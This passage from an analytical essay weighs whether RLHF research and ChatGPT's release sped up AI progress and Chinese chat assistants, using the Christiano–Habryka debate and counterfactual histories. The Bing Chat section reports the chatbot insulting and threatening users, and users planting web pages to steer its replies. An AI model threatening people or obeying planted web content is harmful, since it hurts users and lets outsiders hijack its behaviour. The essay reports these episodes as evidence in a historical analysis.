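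Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent substitute either, because Schulman also cared about safety. He guessed that Schulman would have left RLHF alone if Christiano had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

They also disagreed about what SFT could do. Habryka thought RLHF gave developers much finer control than SFT, including over controversial statements, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought the biggest problem was their base models, which were far weaker than GPT-3.5. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its design as a conversational assistant, its ease of use and the public's ignorance of how good language models had already become.

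Other users' impressions were mixed. One commenter, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, noticed a big improvement from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, which had only supervised fine-tuning, and a less clear improvement from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, which had PPO. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests, but thought ChatGPT was much better at dialogue on the day it came out. Neither had a controlled comparison. The InstructGPT result is better evidence. Contractors preferred the PPO model to the SFT model about 73% of the time, which suggests that both commenters were partly right.

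### What happened with Bing Chat

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which used an OpenAI model and was called Sydney internally. It soon became notorious for insulting and threatening users. Gwern, a writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka treated this as a natural experiment. If Gwern was right, the next best method had produced what Habryka called an "economically unviable" product, and he predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

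Another commenter thought that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA didn't, even though neither had RLHF. Bing Chat also searched the web, and some users planted pages to steer its replies. ChatGPT couldn't search the web at the time, so nobody could attack it that way. Bing Chat is weak evidence for what RLHF does, because poor training data or web search could also explain its behavior, and there was only a guess about how Microsoft had trained the model.

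However, the discussion produced a good argument for Habryka's side. Gwern pointed out that average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a model behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it. Another commenter guessed that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does more to prevent bad ones, and that a large company decides whether to release a chatbot based mostly on its bad answers.

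The Fudan and ByteDance experiments support that guess, since PPO helped their English model far more with harmful requests than with requests for help. The content rules gave Chinese companies particular reason to care about bad answers. Even so, Alibaba released a chat model that had probably been through SFT alone, so at least one large company didn't consider RLHF essential for a launch.

### Weeks of progress

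Christiano and Habryka then tried to estimate how ChatGPT's release had affected AI progress. Habryka first guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. He thought this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that the success of products explained half of that variation. Product success would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT for 8% to 20% of that amount.

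The $10 billion figure seemed unreasonable to Christiano until he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment. He could accept it as a 2% to 5% increase in total investment. He guessed that such an increase would bring powerful AI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only one year. Allowing for everything else, he estimated the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks.

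Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought each dollar drawn in by ChatGPT would speed up powerful AI three to five times as much as a dollar of other AI spending, because more of the money would go directly towards that goal. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between Google and Microsoft much worse.

These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and the two men disagreed more about RLHF itself. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, so he would attribute hardly any of his 1 to 4 weeks to RLHF.

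Christiano also objected to how Habryka assigned credit. He argued that if the transformer, better chips and the decisions of Google's managers were credited as generously, the effects would add up to far more than the total investment. But such effects don't have to add up to the total. As another commenter explained, if neither of two founders would have started a company alone, the whole company depended on each of them. ChatGPT may likewise have needed both a strong base model and RLHF, so showing that it needed the base model doesn't show that it could have done without RLHF.

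### Would others have done it anyway?

About three weeks after Christiano's post appeared, the AI safety company Conjecture published a direct criticism of his reasoning. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that obvious ideas could go unused for a long time because few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning and, before ChatGPT, they felt little market pressure. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason in steps. A small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a language model, knew about the technique for a few years before it became widely known and laboratories began training models to use it.

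The example shows that a useful trick can stay obscure for years, even one that takes no effort to try. RLHF takes much more work, so it might have stayed unused for longer. But researchers had been publishing on learning from human preferences since well before 2017, so the basic idea was hardly obscure.

Conjecture also argues that progress compounds, so a small early step can bring catastrophe significantly closer. But if AI capability doubles every year and one invention raises it by 5%, every later milestone arrives just 26 days sooner, whether it is one year away or ten, even though the invention's effect on capability keeps growing. The time saved would increase for later milestones only if the invention also raised the growth rate. RLHF probably didn't do that by itself, but ChatGPT may have, because it attracted money and people to the field.

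Another of its objections is harder to answer. If every alignment researcher excuses a small acceleration because others would have caused it anyway, the accelerations add up, and some of those others may be alignment researchers making the same excuse.

### Delay and catching up

Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would have gained less time than it seemed to. He expected that people would have kept underestimating language models, invested less for a while, and then caught up abruptly when they saw their mistake. AI researchers call unused potential in existing models an overhang. Conjecture objected that there is no clear line between using up an overhang and discovering new capabilities.

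Later in 2023, Christiano estimated the effect in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He guessed that if the world slowed AI down by a year, half to two-thirds of that delay would later be lost because developers would find the easy improvements faster, leaving a real delay of four to six months. By then he thought the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done more harm than good, though far less harm than a general acceleration of AI. He said he had expected RLHF to happen at some point and that his work had mostly brought it forward.

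The investment boom since then has made some people doubt the overhang argument. One reader of a 2026 post on the subject had once found the argument extremely convincing, but wrote that if the boom had come four years later, four more years of better chips wouldn't have made progress much faster. Another commenter defended a narrower version, in which an early start means that AI passes through its most dangerous stages more slowly because fewer chips are available then. We can't infer from either view how quickly a company could catch up on something as cheap as training a chatbot.

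### The case in 2026

The fullest later assessment is *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), which examines who the "others" in Christiano's argument would have been. Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote that the people most likely to have built something like ChatGPT if OpenAI hadn't were also researchers with alignment motives, who were telling themselves that someone else would do it anyway.

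By 2022, DeepMind had trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF. Habryka overlooked it, but it fits his argument, because Geoffrey Irving led the work after moving from OpenAI, where he had led the first RLHF project on language models. Former OpenAI staff also built Anthropic's assistant.

Even Schulman's work involved alignment researchers. By 2021 he was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, and he presented it partly as an alignment project, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers joined for that reason. WebGPT already answered questions and was trained with RLHF, and one researcher who was around the team at the time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

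Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who hadn't expected Sparrow to work because just using reinforcement learning "seemed too easy", but later concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." DeepMind was famous for reinforcement learning, so if its head was sceptical in about 2022, we can't assume that a company without safety researchers would have tried RLHF early. But Hassabis let the team go ahead, and Sparrow succeeded.

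To show that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was no substitute for RLHF, Ngo cites the finding that people preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, but he wrongly says that this GPT-3 had been through SFT. He needs to compare SFT and RLHF models of equal size, and that comparison favours RLHF much less strongly.

His main observation, that the same circle of people was behind all three early chatbots, has two possible explanations. Perhaps only people worried about alignment would have bothered with RLHF, or perhaps they developed it first and published it, so nobody else needed to develop it independently. Events after ChatGPT slightly favour the second explanation, because Meta, Zhipu, Alibaba and Baichuan all built RLHF systems within about ten months. They clearly had the motive once they could see the reward. However, they also had the papers to work from, and we have no example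 of a company that had the motive but not the papers.

The replies to Ngo show little agreement. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise AI systems, thought Christiano's reasons mostly looked solid in retrospect, and that it was basically inevitable that progress on alignment makes AI easier to sell. Another commenter guessed that the AI safety community had sped up AI by two to four years at most. That is far more than Habryka's 16 weeks, but this guess covers everything the community did, including its part in making language models larger. Christiano himself had written that safety researchers' work on training language models was a better reason to criticize them than their work on RLHF. Ngo doubts that anyone can estimate such effects reliably, and mainly accuses people of choosing the estimates that suit them.

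*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* imagines a history without the safety-minded founders. In it, people first learn about language models in a "productivity spring" in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's actual release. Its author is wary of building arguments on fiction, and the date isn't a forecast, but the scenario is a reminder that a world without safety researchers would differ from ours in more than RLHF.

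### From AI progress to Chinese assistants

The estimates in weeks are for the arrival of powerful AI, so we can't use them as the delay to Chinese chat assistants. Because the date of powerful AI depends on chips, money and research worldwide, a single product changes it only slightly. A chat assistant is a much smaller project, and a company with a base model can make one in a few months. ChatGPT could easily have brought powerful AI forward by two weeks and Chinese assistants forward by a year.

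The time OpenAI took is also a poor guide, because Chinese companies had little use for RLHF during most of the nearly five years between the 2017 paper and InstructGPT.

The effect of a later arrival depends on when companies wanted the method. The InstructGPT paper came out almost nine months before ChatGPT. In that time Baidu trained a chatbot on preferences, without reinforcement learning, and there is little sign of other large Chinese companies acting on the paper. Less than four months after ChatGPT's release, Zhipu listed RLHF among its training methods. If the recipe had been published six months later and ChatGPT had still come out on the same day, Chinese companies would probably have lost no time. A 20-month delay would have set them back by up to a year.

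This is a small example of the overhang Christiano described. Companies could already have used the method from public papers, and they rushed to adopt it when they saw its value.

Three imagined histories help to separate the effects of the method, its publication and the product. Each leaves out one of these and otherwise stays as close to the real history as possible. The dates and delays are rough judgements.

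| What is missing | Likely substitute | When | Delay to Chinese assistants with RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 paper and the work that grew out of it | Schulman's team, or researchers at Google | 2022 to 2024 | None to about two years |
| The InstructGPT paper | Anthropic's paper | April 2022 | None to a few months |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4, Claude or a chatbot from Google | 2023 or 2024 | A few months to more than a year |

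### No 2017 paper

If Christiano and his colleagues had never started working on learning from human preferences, and nobody at OpenAI had later trained GPT-2 on such preferences, PPO and the transformer would still exist. We assume that GPT-3 would too.

The academics who had taught robots from rankings had the basic loop by 2012, but they showed no sign of turning to language models. Natasha Jaques and her colleagues were closer, because they had already used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on dialogue models and would only have needed to learn the reward from comparisons. Google was also close by early 2022, when LaMDA predicted people's ratings of its replies and used the predictions to choose among them. To reach RLHF, Google would have had to use the predicted ratings as a reward for training.

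Schulman is still the most likely candidate, since he knew more about PPO than anyone and turned to language models after GPT-3. He would have started in about 2020, without the reward models, trained contractors and code that OpenAI's alignment researchers had assembled since 2018. The InstructGPT paper came about a year and a half after OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries, and about four years after Irving's larger team started. OpenAI spent some of those four years working with models that were too weak, a problem Schulman wouldn't have had. If he had needed two to four years, RLHF for language models would have arrived between 2022 and 2024.

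The effect on China depends on who was right about ChatGPT. If Christiano was right, OpenAI could have trained a chatbot on good example dialogues and had much the same success in late 2022. Chinese companies would have rushed to copy it, as they did in reality, and their first assistants would have looked like Alibaba's early SFT model. They would have added RLHF perhaps a year or two later than they actually did. If Habryka was right, a ChatGPT without RLHF might have disappointed people or embarrassed OpenAI, and the rush in China would have come later.

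Chinese companies would also have had to wait for DPO, because its inventors derived it from the objective used in RLHF. The automatic checks that DeepSeek used for mathematics and code don't depend on human preferences, so they might not have been delayed, but training with them wouldn't have made a model better at tasks like writing letters.

### No InstructGPT paper

Suppose OpenAI had developed InstructGPT and ChatGPT but not published the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries had already described the main steps of RLHF. Anthropic's account of the method appeared a month after the actual InstructGPT paper and included comparisons that anyone could download.

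Without the InstructGPT paper, Chinese teams would have missed some useful details. Alibaba's researchers would have had to find their own fix for the alignment tax. Zhipu used a different one, mixing example answers rather than pretraining text into PPO, which suggests that a competent team could have found a fix in weeks or months. Teams would also have lacked OpenAI's labelling instructions and its evidence that PPO beat SFT on real customers' requests, though ChatGPT's popularity would largely have made up for the missing evidence.

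Secrecy would have mattered more if every American and British laboratory had practised it from 2019. A Chinese team in 2023 would have had the 2017 paper on robots and games, and a very good chatbot to study from the outside. The Fudan and ByteDance researchers had all the papers, and their first PPO runs still failed without obvious signs. So without the later papers, working out the method for language models might well have taken another year. In the meantime, companies could have trained models on ChatGPT's answers.

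But a method is hard to keep secret for that long, because people change jobs. When Irving moved to DeepMind, he couldn't tell his new colleagues about OpenAI's unreleased models. According to a history that Ngo quotes, he still convinced them they were in a race.

In the 2023 interview, Patel asked Christiano how worried he was that China would read published alignment research and use it for its own ends. Christiano agreed that the techniques work for anybody's goals. He thought that getting AI to do what its user wants is part of making the technology work at all, so progress on it also adds to harms other than an AI takeover, including the use of AI by authoritarian governments. He still thought the work was worth doing because it made a takeover less likely. For a single paper, though, the imagined history suggests that publishing did little harm. Once Anthropic and others were publishing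 too, OpenAI's silence would have delayed Chinese companies by a few months at most.

### No ChatGPT

In the last alternative history, all the papers come out, but OpenAI keeps selling its models to developers and never releases a free public chatbot. Christiano told Patel that GPT-4, or failing that an improved version of it, would then quite likely have caused the sensation. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT.

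OpenAI wasn't the only company that could have released a popular chatbot. Ngo credits Anthropic with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, and one of his readers recalls hearing that Claude was already usable and that Anthropic held it back for fear of speeding up the race. DeepMind had its own chatbot, Sparrow. With three laboratories this close, a popular chatbot would probably have appeared within a year or so even without ChatGPT. It might have taken longer if the other companies had kept holding back, since ChatGPT ended their restraint.

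Chinese companies would probably have waited for others to develop the method, since Zhipu's and Alibaba's own accounts trace the surge of interest to ChatGPT. Wang Xiaochuan founded Baichuan a little over four months after ChatGPT came out, and without ChatGPT he might have founded the company later or not at all. Baidu is the main exception, but it was trying to make conversation more engaging, a narrower aim than building a general assistant.

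If the sensation had come a year late, Chinese assistants might have been less than a year behind, because by then the companies might have had better base models and more papers to learn from. Companies that, like Baichuan, began training base models only because of the sensation would have made up less of the time, since training a base model takes much longer than adding RLHF.

Without ChatGPT, developers would still have had model answers to copy, because OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, the model that Alpaca imitated, a few days earlier. But Vicuna depended on conversations that ChatGPT's users had shared, and no such collection would have existed until another chatbot became popular.
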